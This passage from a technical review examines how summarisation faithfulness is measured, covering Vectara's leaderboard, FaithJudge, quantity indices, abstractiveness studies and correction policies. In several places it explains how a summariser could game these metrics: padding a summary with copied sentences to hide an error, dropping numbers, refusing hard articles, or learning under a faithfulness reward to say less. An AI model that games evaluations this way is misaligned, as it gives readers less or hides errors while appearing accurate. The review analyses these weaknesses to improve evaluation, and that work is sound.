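A second experiment paired summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent with minimally corrected versions. QuestEval did not score the corrected versions meaningfully higher. Scores on most of the other metrics rose a lot when the researchers left the error in place and added random sentences copied from the source. An average would behave like this, because copied sentences score close to 1 and dilute the effect of the wrong one. A system could therefore hide an error by padding the summary, as well as avoid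 one by leaving details out. Both become more likely if developers use the metric as a training reward.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model prompted to rate consistency, was much harder to fool. Its ratings responded to corrections but hardly at all to empty phrases. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge. When given Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles.

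### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Each model receives the same articles and the same prompt, which asks for a concise, factual summary using only the information in the passage. The summary may not exceed 20% of the original's length, but there is no minimum. A classifier called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is therefore HHEM's estimate of the percentage of summaries that contain hallucinations.

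A model may also reply that it cannot summarise the text. Vectara leaves such refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the percentage of articles a model did summarise as its answer rate. Without the answer rate, refusals could make the hallucination rate very misleading. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries. If it refused five of those ten articles, its hallucination rate would fall to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. Its answer rate would be 95%, just high enough to appear in the chart of top models that Vectara published with the current version of the leaderboard.

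A refusal omits everything and lowers the answer rate. A summary that leaves out only the difficult numbers still counts as a normal answer. The only published statistic that might reveal this omission is the average word count of each model's summaries.

The current version of Vectara's leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The earlier version used 1,000 mostly short articles. Vectara launched the new version in late 2025, just after Gemini 3 Pro came out. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These figures are no longer current. dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a page about the project's code, lists an update on 11 May 2026.

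It is surprising that a small model did so much better than stronger ones, and length is one possible explanation. With independent errors, as in the earlier worked example, the share of error-free summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each of *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being wrong. The ratio of claims needed to explain two different error rates is then the same whatever *p* is:

log(1 − 0.136) / log(1 − 0.033) = 4.4

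Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to contain 4.4 times as many claims as Flash-Lite's for length alone to explain the difference. If the average lengths on the leaderboard show that its summaries are only slightly longer, most of the difference must have another cause, such as more inference by the stronger model, a higher density of claims or mistakes by the classifier.

In Vectara's own breakdown by article length, hallucination rates generally rose with the length of the article. But summaries can be up to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. The breakdown doesn't show whether the increase comes from the extra claims in the summary, from the difficulty of reading a long text, or from a classifier that is less reliable on long texts.

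Average length is also a poor guide to how specific a summary is. GPT-4's summaries of the financial reports discussed earlier were nearly twice as long as Claude 2.1's but contained half as many numbers. A model that replaced every figure with a phrase such as "a substantial increase" might write longer summaries and still get a lower hallucination rate.

### FaithJudge

The classifier is another source of uncertainty. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Vectara, tested an open version of HHEM on four sets of human-annotated summaries. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries and the share of consistent summaries classified correctly. Guessing scores 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it assessed whole summaries, and the best method, a prompted GPT-4o, averaged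 77.4%. The current leaderboard uses a later, commercial version of HHEM, whose accuracy may differ.

Tamber and colleagues' alternative, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article and the summary to be judged, along with other summaries of the same article in which annotators have marked and commented on the hallucinated passages. These examples come from FaithBench, which has ten summaries for each of 75 articles. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best existing method. FaithBench is harder than a random selection because it consists of articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed.

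FaithJudge also covers question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The summary-only rates below combine results for FaithBench and a second collection, RAGTruth.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.3% | 14.9% |
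| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% | 28.4% |

These results are from early 2025. The later *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first across all tasks, with 6.3%.

Although GPT-3.5-Turbo was already an old model in 2025, it did about as well on FaithJudge's summarisation tasks as GPT-4o and slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 was also the model that left numbers out of more than half of its summaries of financial reports. Vagueness may have helped it on FaithJudge too, but we can't tell from the ranking, because FaithJudge does not measure how much a summary includes.

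Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They treat usefulness as separate from faithfulness and point out that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the whole article. Unlike Vectara's main leaderboard, FaithJudge counts a response as a hallucination if it fails to summarise the article in any meaningful way. Refusing therefore does not improve a model's rate, although a vague but recognisable summary would still pass.

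### When people rate informativeness separately

The comparison by Liu and colleagues shows how much a single score can hide. They tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against human-written reference summaries of Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. For 1,820 of these sources, three crowd workers each rated all six summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing which one a human had written.

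The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human writers on coherence. The models' summaries were less informative even though they were longer relative to their sources. To check whether the models had seen the references during training, the researchers had people write 120 new summaries. With these, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of source.

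Claim-checking gave a different result for the scientific papers. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the source as evidence, the references for these papers scored 0.689, below all five models, which averaged 0.741. On the other four kinds of source, the references scored about 0.06 higher than the models. The references for the scientific papers are news articles for a general audience, and their writers often add background that the paper lacks. Information missing from the source also explains the low scores of the news references from XSum and XL-Sum.

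A ranking by claim precision would put the human science writers last, even though the crowd workers rated the writers' summaries more informative and more faithful. The ratings are also limited, because the crowd workers had no list of important facts and judged informativeness by overall impression. It is difficult to read a long novel or law closely enough to notice every omission.

A small case study in the same paper shows how an error count can favour a vaguer text. Liu and colleagues had each of the five models write an abstract of the paper and found eight errors across them. Claude wrote that there were eight linguistic metrics when there were seven. Qwen reported that the human advantage was greatest on one factuality metric, at 0.08 to 0.13, a range that the paper does not give for any single metric. The researchers' own abstract gives the number of datasets and models but no numerical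 results, so it could not contain an error in one.

### Checklists that count omissions

To count omissions, an evaluator needs to decide in advance what a summary should contain. Dou and colleagues did this for civil-rights lawsuits, using a list of 26 items that experts had designed for an earlier study. A language model extracts each item from the model-written summary and from the legal expert's summary, then compares the two. An item with a single value, such as the filing date, scores 1 if the values match, 0.5 if one contains the other, and 0 otherwise. For an item with several values, such as the parties to a case, the software matches them one by one.

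The half mark lets the measure detect vagueness as well as complete omission. Suppose the checklist for the pool story contains its five important facts, all of which are in the expert's summary. The vague summary earns one point for the decision to close the pool. It earns half a point for mentioning a saving without the amount and another half for mentioning opposition without the number of signatures. It earns nothing for the two dates, which it omits. Its recall, the share of the expert's information that it captures, is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%, halfway between the strict coverage of 20% and the lenient 60%. Its precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%, whereas its claim precision was 100%.

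Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. For ten of the models, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than hallucination in these summaries.

The figures probably understate the difference. Precision here is measured against the expert's summary, so a correct detail that the expert left out counts as a mismatch. A precision of 66.6% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the details were hallucinated. But some of the missing recall may reflect reasonable disagreement about what to include.

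A checklist also omits some facts. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fitted none of the 26 items, such as whether the case was closed, with an average of 6.8 of these facts per summary. They score such facts separately. The comparison is imperfect too, as the best of the five language models they tested as evaluators agreed with human annotators on 74% of single-value comparisons. Someone also has to write a new checklist for every kind of document, which may be why general leaderboards don't use them.

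### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues propose a measure that needs no checklist and deals specifically with quantities. Their Quantity Hallucination Index compares the quantities in the source (*S*), the reference summary (*R*) and the generated summary (*G*). Two quantities match if they are the same, if they are within 5% of each other, or if one follows from the other by arithmetic or by working out a date. Vertical bars mean "the number of quantities in", and ∩ marks the quantities that sets have in common. The index has five terms:

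- Extractiveness: EF = 3|*S*∩*R*∩*G*| / (|*S*| + |*R*| + |*G*|)
- Positive hallucination: PH = 2|*R*∩*G*| / (|*R*| + |*G*|)
- Over focus: OF = 2|*S*∩*G*| / (|*S*| + |*G*|)
- Negative hallucination: NH = the share of the quantities in *G* that are in neither *S* nor *R*
- Lost focus: LF = (|*R*| − |*S*∩*R*| + |*S*∩*R*∩*G*|) / (|*R*| + |*G*|)

The formula treats the first two as desirable and the rest as undesirable:

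QHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

Suppose that the source contains two quantities and the reference includes both. The table shows the result for four possible summaries.

| Summary | EF | PH | OF | NH | LF | QHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keeps one, omits one | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Keeps one, gets one wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
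| Omits both | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The order of the first three is sensible, since an omission lowers the score less than an error does. But the differences are small, and a perfect summary gets only 0.50 because the formula penalises it for quantities it shares with the source.

The lost-focus term also moves in the wrong direction. Katwe and colleagues say it measures reference content missing from the summary, so it should rise when the summary omits something. In the table it falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which slightly offsets the penalty for the omission. If the term were the number of missing reference quantities divided by |*R*| + |*G*|, the complete summary would score 0.54 and the next two would stay at 0.46 and 0.42.

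Katwe and colleagues credit this term with catching the missing loan provisions. The source text they quote contains four quantities, and the summary has three of them. If the reference included all four, the printed formula would lower the quantity index from 0.50 to 0.49.

A summary with no quantities may escape the penalty completely, because its share of unsupported quantities is zero divided by zero, which leaves the index undefined. Katwe and colleagues take the harmonic mean of this index and similar ones for named entities and for relations between them, leaving out any index that is undefined. If the other two indices are both 0.50, a summary that omits one of the two quantities gets a combined score of 0.49, while one that omits both gets 0.50. The published rule does not handle this case separately, though the software may.

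The index also depends heavily on the reference. If the source has a third quantity that the reference leaves out, a summary that correctly includes all three scores 0.45, lower than the 0.51 for a summary with only the reference's two.

The example scores in the paper don't help to interpret the index, because one of them is a quantity score of 0.95 and the printed formula can't give more than 0.64. That maximum is 2e / (2e + 3), which results when both desirable terms have their maximum value of 1 and the other three are 0.

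The evidence from human ratings is also weak. Across the 16 systems in SummEval, the index correlated at 0.39 with the average human rating and at only 0.07 with consistency ratings. With so few systems, even the larger figure could easily be due to chance. Reporting precision and coverage for quantities separately would be simpler. In the table's example, omitting one quantity leaves precision at 100% and halves coverage, while getting one wrong halves both.

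### How annotators treat vague sentences

Human annotators usually label a summary as either faithful or unfaithful, and a vague sentence normally counts as faithful. The pool story supports the sentence "The move will save money", so an annotator who checks only for support will find no error.

Some vague sentences are harder to classify because their truth depends on interpretation. If a share price fell by 5%, one annotator might accept "shares fell sharply" and another might reject it. FaithBench labels unclear cases "questionable", and 67 of its 750 summaries have this label. FaithJudge classed 38 of these as hallucinated and 29 as consistent. Tamber and colleagues excluded all 67 when they calculated FaithJudge's accuracy of 84%.

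Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, propose a separate category for ambiguous summaries, which have more than one correct interpretation in the context of the source and would be judged differently for faithfulness depending on the interpretation. Their example is a summary of a speech by Angela Merkel, made "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but the source does not support it if it means that Trump commented on both subjects. They list 16 types of ambiguity and add ambiguity labels to an existing set of meeting summaries.

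Under this definition, leaving out a detail makes a summary ambiguous only if one of the remaining readings is unsupported. "The pool will shut" omits the date but is not ambiguous. The earlier example "two patients died", shortened from "two patients died within 30 days", is probably ambiguous because only one of its two readings is supported.

Koupaee and colleagues look for ambiguous summaries by having several language models debate each one. Half the models are told to start from the position that the summary is faithful, and half from the position that it is not. They recommend removing ambiguous summaries before measuring faithfulness, so that annotators are not penalised for choosing one valid reading over another. That would make the labels more consistent, but on a leaderboard it would work like leaving out refusals. If a system's vague wording made many of its summaries ambiguous,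 its error rate would cover only the rest.

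## Does more rewording mean more errors?

Within a single system, more rewording generally means more errors. When researchers made the same summariser copy less, human judges found more unsupported sentences. But systems that reword to the same degree can differ in accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the model and its training data matter too. Rewording is different from leaving out details, since a summary can reword its source and keep every figure, or copy sentences from it and still omit them all. The main studies compared the amount of rewording with errors and did not count dates or numbers. Few studies have measured the effect of rewording in summaries by models from 2025 or 2026.

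### Wording and content

Abstractiveness concerns a summary's wording, while informativeness concerns its content. Either can change without the other, as four faithful sentences about the Mill Lane pool show:

| | With a figure | Without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "The closure will save the council £240,000 a year." | "The pool will shut." |
| Reworded | "Axing the baths cuts annual spending by £240,000." | "Axing the baths cuts spending." |

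Every word of the first copied sentence comes from the source, but only two of the eight words in the reworded sentence with the same figure do ("the" and "£240,000"). Both sentences give the amount the council will save.

A summariser can therefore become more faithful either by copying more or by leaving out doubtful details. Copying more may make the wording clumsy or longer, while leaving out details gives the reader less information. A faithfulness score alone can't show which of these happened.

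Copying the source's words does not guarantee detail. Most of the models in Lyu and Ke's test reused more of the source's words than the researchers did but wrote less specifically.

Limiting a summary's length can reduce errors without changing how much the system rewords. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, a length limit lowered the rate of unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for another model, Jais-70B. According to the study, a separate test is needed to measure how much useful information the limit removes.

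### Copying and fusing sentences

*FEQA*, which proposed a question-answering metric, also examined how older summarisers build their sentences. It sorted the sentences by how they reuse the source:

- **Sentence extraction** copies a whole sentence.
- **Span extraction** copies an unbroken part of one, such as "The pool will shut".
- **Word extraction** deletes words from one sentence, as in "Tarnley council voted to close the swimming pool".
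- **Fusion** joins pieces of two or more sentences in their original order.

Fusion can produce a false sentence entirely from copied words. Joining "The pool will" to "save the council £240,000 a year" gives "The pool will save the council £240,000 a year", but the saving comes from closing the pool. Word extraction can be faithful and still omit a quantity, such as the date of the vote in the example above.

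The researchers excluded sentences that copied all or an unbroken part of a source sentence. From the rest, they took 200 meaningful sentences per system and dataset and asked people whether the source supported them. The table compares the results with the share of three-word sequences that do not appear in the source.

| Dataset | System | New three-word sequences | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
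| CNN/DailyMail | PtGen | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSUM | 39% | 95% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-Up | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| XSum | PtGen | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 98% | 61% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 99% | 39% |

PtGen and BERTSUM both reworded far more on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail and were much less faithful there. The study concludes that as systems copy less, unfaithful sentences become more common and the systems tend to join unrelated passages and invent details. However, XSum's reference summaries also contain many unsupported facts, so the gap between the datasets is not due to rewording alone. The pattern is weak within CNN/DailyMail, where BERTSUM had three times PtGen's share of new sequences but was much more faithful.

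PtGen's 70% faithfulness rate also applies only to the sentences it did not copy outright. On CNN/DailyMail, about 70% of its sentences were whole source sentences or unbroken parts of them. If all of those were faithful, about 91% of all its sentences would be faithful.

A model can also attach a copied detail to the wrong event. Bottom-Up, for example, wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth.

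### One model, different amounts of rewording

A better test changes how much a model copies while keeping the model and the articles the same. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this with four versions of BART. One was trained on CNN/DailyMail, one on XSum, and two on Multi-News, which pairs groups of news articles with summaries by professional editors. One Multi-News version received the first 800 words of each group and the other the first 500.

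To control copying, they multiplied the probability of a summary by a penalty for every run of words it copied:

λ(*f*) = 2^(−|*f*|² / *h*²)

Here |*f*| is the length of the copied run, and *h* is the length at which the penalty halves the probability. With *h* = 4, a run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight cuts it to one-sixteenth, while two separate runs of four cut it only to a quarter. The penalty therefore falls mainly on long copied passages. A smaller *h* produces more rewording. Dividing the probability by λ, instead of multiplying by it, rewards copying.

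They measured the result with an abstractiveness score called MINT:

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *l*)

The first four terms are the proportions of the summary's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the source. The last, *l*, is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the summary. It stays high when a copied sentence has only a word or two changed. A summary that copies whole sentences in order scores 0%, and the score approaches 100% as the wording becomes entirely new.

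The 17 combinations of model and setting each produced 600 summaries, or 10,200 in all. Three online workers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary against the nine most similar sentences in the source. Dreyer and colleagues use "factuality" to mean faithfulness. The table gives the percentage of sentences judged faithful, with the MINT score in brackets.

| Training data | Most copying | No constraint | Most rewording |
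|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 94.8% (10%) | 91.2% (18%) | 76.7% (71%) |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82.2% (27%) | 73.5% (37%) | 53.5% (76%) |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 73.5% (34%) | 66.5% (46%) | 46.5% (80%) |
| XSum | 53.7% (56%) | 45.3% (81%) | 40.7% (88%) |

In all four versions, faithfulness fell as rewording increased. In a straight-line fit to each version's results, a 10-point rise in MINT went with a drop in faithfulness of about 2.8 points for CNN/DailyMail, 5.4 and 5.7 for the two Multi-News versions, and 3.9 for XSum.

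The constraint might cause errors simply by changing the wording the model would otherwise produce. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reward for copying also changes the wording, and faithfulness rose under that reward.

The versions also differed at similar levels of rewording. The CNN/DailyMail version was faithful 76.7% of the time at a MINT score of 71%, and the XSum version 51.7% of the time at 75%. Dreyer and colleagues used the trend lines to estimate faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%, a measure they call F@50. The estimates were 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two Multi-News versions, and 56.7% for XSum. They attribute the gap between the Multi-News versions to the cut at 500 words, which removed more of the facts that appear in the reference summaries and so led that version to hallucinate more.

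Other systems showed an equally large gap. On CNN/DailyMail, BART and Bottom-Up both had MINT scores of about 17%, but 91.2% of BART's sentences were faithful, compared with 67.3% of Bottom-Up's.

Dreyer and colleagues argue that comparisons of faithfulness should take rewording into account. Their adjusted score gives faithfulness *F* twice the weight of abstractiveness *A*:

adjusted score = (2*F* + *A*) / 3

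The CNN/DailyMail version scores 66.7 without a constraint and 74.7 with the most rewording, even though the share of unfaithful sentences rises from about 9% to 23%. A reader who cares mainly about accuracy would prefer the lower-scoring summaries. The formula also doesn't measure how much information a summary contains, so "Axing the baths cuts spending" would score very well.

### Comparing a system with a control

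If copying improves faithfulness, a new method might look successful just because it copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) accounted for this in their comparison in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They used the Gigaword dataset, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, and the WikiHow dataset, where the task is to summarise a paragraph of instructions in one sentence.

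They sorted each dataset's training examples by the share of words in the reference summary that came from the source, divided them into four groups, and trained a separate BART model on each. None of the four was trained specifically for faithfulness, so the differences between them show how much faithfulness a system can gain by copying more. Three online workers judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

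On Gigaword, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source and was faithful 72% of the time. The one that copied most took 87% and was faithful 89% of the time. On WikiHow, faithfulness rose from 81% to 90% as the share of copied words rose from 68% to 91%. (One table in the paper appears to swap the two WikiHow columns, and these figures follow the order in its other tables.)

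Joining the four points on a graph gives a trade-off curve. A system above the curve is more faithful than a control that copies equally often, and a system below it is less faithful. Ladhak and colleagues compared the curve with an ordinary BART model trained on all the examples and with two methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation, the older method, discards whole training summaries with a high loss, while DAE training uses only the words that a checker marks as supported.

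The table gives the share of copied words, the faithfulness score and the distance from the curve in percentage points. The distances are calculated on the assumption that the curve runs straight between the control models.

| System | Gigaword: copied | Faithful | Distance | WikiHow: copied | Faithful | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 | 82.8% | 86.9% | −1.2 |
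| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 | 84.9% | 87.8% | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 | 84.2% | 88.8% | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 | 78.7% | 87.8% | +1.2 |

The two earlier methods, Loss Truncation and DAE training, were more faithful than ordinary BART but also copied more. Loss Truncation fell below the curve on both datasets, and DAE training was above it only on WikiHow. With 200 articles per system, chance could move a score by about two points, so many of these distances from the curve are too small to interpret. The results show that copying could account for most of the earlier methods' apparent gains, but they don't prove that the methods were useless.

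Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes one summary from each of the four control models and estimates the faithfulness of each with a classifier trained on the human judgements. It then chooses the summary that copies least among those that pass a faithfulness threshold. On both datasets, the chosen summaries copied less than ordinary BART's and were about one point more faithful.

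Choosing summaries using the human judgements themselves worked much better. On Gigaword, the chosen summaries were faithful 98% of the time and took only 64% of their words from the source. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries. Even so, at least one of the four models had usually written a faithful summary, and the difficulty was in identifying it.

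### Dates and numbers on the trade-off curves

Together, the two studies show that rewording tends to make BART's summaries less faithful, and that training and selection can change the size of this effect. Neither study counted how many quantities the summaries kept.

In an example from Ladhak and colleagues, a WikiHow passage advised people with inflammatory bowel disease to drink at least eight glasses of water a day. Ordinary BART and DAE training both produced "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and the selector chose "Drink plenty of fluids to stay hydrated". The selector's version is slightly more abstractive, but none of the summaries includes the amount. Including the eight glasses would not improve a summary's position on the trade-off curve.

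Dreyer and colleagues' constraint may encourage vagueness, because a date is hard to express in new words. With *h* = 2, copying "on 14 March" from the source cuts a summary's probability by 79%, while writing "in March", which copies only "March", cuts it by 16%. If the constraint did remove dates and numbers, the most reworded summaries had fewer details to get wrong, and rewording that kept the same level of detail would cause more errors than the slopes suggest.

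The constraint does not always remove dates and numbers. One article described a panda cub's debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The most reworded of three summaries kept the day and the duration but attached them to the wrong event, saying that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

Dreyer and colleagues also asked people whether unconstrained summaries or those reworded at the *h* = 4 setting were more informative. For CNN/DailyMail, 46.5% preferred the reworded summary and 36.5% the unconstrained one. For the 800-word Multi-News version, 34.7% preferred the reworded summary and 39.8% the unconstrained one, and for XSum most people saw no difference. Moderate rewording did not consistently make summaries less informative. But the instructions defined an informative summary partly as one with fewer unimportant details, so a missing date might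 not have counted against a summary.

### Why pruned models hallucinate less

Pruning sets some of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero so that the model needs less computing power to run. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights from five models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and compared the pruned models' summaries with those of the originals. They used two pruning methods and five datasets covering news, legal contracts and clinical trials. The pruned models were significantly less likely to hallucinate in 284 of 300 comparisons, according to automatic metrics.

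People then compared original and pruned summaries of 100 news articles. The table shows how often they judged each version worse.

| Problem | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hallucination | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important information missing | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Pruning clearly reduced hallucination in Llama 2 7B, but the pruned model also left out important information more often. Pruning made a negligible difference to hallucination in Mistral 7B. The judges sometimes disagreed about subtler omissions, such as missing dates.

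Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning a model removes some of the knowledge stored in its weights, so it has to rely more on the source. In support of this, summaries by models with half their weights removed shared more wording with the source, and summaries with more overlap generally had a lower estimated risk of hallucination.

Copying is probably not the full explanation. In the Llama 2 models, overlap with the source fell until about 30% of the weights had been removed and then rose, but the estimated hallucination risk was already falling before the overlap rose. For Llama 2 13B, one measure of risk relative to the original model fell from 0.98 with 10% of the weights removed to 0.90 with 30% removed. In addition, two of the three metrics compare individual sentences with the source, so they tend to give copied text better scores.

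### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence on rewording comes from question answering. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested how Qwen3.5 and Llama models answer questions from supplied passages. Depending on the dataset, sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copied. In an existing set of answers labelled by humans, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

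At those human-labelled rates, if a system copied 20% of its sentences, 89.9% of all its sentences would be supported. Copying 80% would raise the figure to 96.0% without making the reworded sentences any more reliable.

Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise its share of supported sentences. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the model reworded less and gave less information. The proportion of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and a score for including the expected short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

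However, the error rate for new wording can be lowered. Pham and colleagues rewarded models only for sentences that the models had written themselves and that added something to the question, and only when those sentences were supported. Errors in such sentences fell by a median of 38% across models and datasets, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) likewise found that models that copied more had fewer hallucinations in their answers. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that extractive summaries scored highest for faithfulness on MiniCheck, while abstractive summaries shared the most wording with the expected answers.

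*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) encouraged three small language models from 2024 to copy by raising the score of any token that would continue a word pair from the source. When people compared 50 summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, they judged the version that copied more to be more faithful in nine cases, less faithful in four and no different in 37. A nine-to-four split could easily occur by chance. They judged the same version more informative in 24 cases and less informative in 26.

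Some recent work treats rewording itself as a warning sign. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, compare the share of new wording in a summary with the share in its reference:

abstraction ratio = (1 − *c*ₛ)³ / (1 − *c*ᵣ)³

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ are the shares of the summary's and the reference's wording that also appear in the source. They calculate the ratio using word pairs and label any value above 2 as a high risk of hallucination. Of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by a PEGASUS model trained on XSum, 22 were above 2, but they did not check how many of those contained errors. The ratio can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an invention, and it would hardly change if "30 June" replaced "14 March" in a pool summary.

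*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports that prompting models to reason explicitly often brought their summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful. This differs from a trade-off between rewording and faithfulness, since a reference may itself copy heavily from the source.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of human writers with 2026 models suggests that skilled writers can reword without losing accuracy. Crowd workers had rated the human summaries more faithful than the models' summaries, and the human summaries also used a more varied vocabulary and followed the source's order less closely. This evidence is indirect, because a varied vocabulary can still come largely from the source, and the study did not vary the amount of rewording within any one model.

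## Can a summariser be controlled to be both faithful and informative?

Summarisers can be made both faithful and informative to some extent. A few methods have reduced errors with no measured loss of content, by supplying facts alongside the source, deleting unsupported words from the training examples, or linking figures to their explanations before writing. Training that rewards only faithfulness also reduces errors, but partly by teaching the model to leave details out. Few studies count both the correct and incorrect figures left in the summaries, so the effect on dates and numbers is often unclear.

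### Four ways to handle a doubtful number

Suppose a summariser has drafted the sentence "The Mill Lane pool will shut on 14 March" and the date is in doubt. In the story, 14 March is the date of the vote, and the pool shuts on 30 June. A developer could choose any of four policies:

- Delete the date: "The Mill Lane pool will shut."
- Generalise it: "The Mill Lane pool will shut later this year."
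- Check it against the story, and delete it only if the check fails.
- Correct it: if the check fails, find the right date and write "The Mill Lane pool will shut on 30 June."

The table applies each policy to 100 such dates, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The numbers are illustrative and based on three assumptions: the check passes 90% of right dates and 20% of wrong ones, a replacement date is right 90% of the time, and the vague phrase is always true.

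| Policy | Right date | Wrong date | Vague phrase | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every date | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Generalise | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Check | 63 | 6 | 0 | 31 |
| Correct | 91 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting and generalising both remove all 30 errors and all 70 right dates, though generalising leaves a vague phrase that still tells the reader something. Checking removes 24 errors but also 7 right dates. Only correction leaves both fewer errors and more right dates than keeping every date. It leaves slightly more wrong dates than checking does, because some replacements are wrong. About 91% of the remaining dates are right after either checking or correction, so a precision score would not distinguish checking, which gives readers 63 right dates, from correction, which gives them 91.

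A method can correct an error only if the source contains the right answer. If the draft had said that the pool opened in 1974, the story would have offered no other year to replace it with, and deleting the date would have removed an error without lowering coverage. Deletion can therefore improve faithfulness without lowering coverage, as long as it removes only details that the source doesn't support.

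### Supplying facts with the source

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, tried to prevent errors by changing the summariser's input. Their system, FTSum, wrote a headline from the first sentence of a news article and a list of facts that other software had extracted. Most facts consisted of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "repatriation; was postponed; friday". Where the software found no complete fact, it supplied a shorter one, such as a subject and its verb, with any number attached to them. Separate parts of the network processed the sentence and the facts, and a third part, the gate, set the weight of each as the system wrote. By the end of training, the gate gave the facts about 59% of the weight on average.

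The facts helped FTSum match verbs with the right subjects. One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme. An ordinary system wrote that the Muslims themselves had been postponed and that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. FTSum's headline, "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", was identical to the reference.

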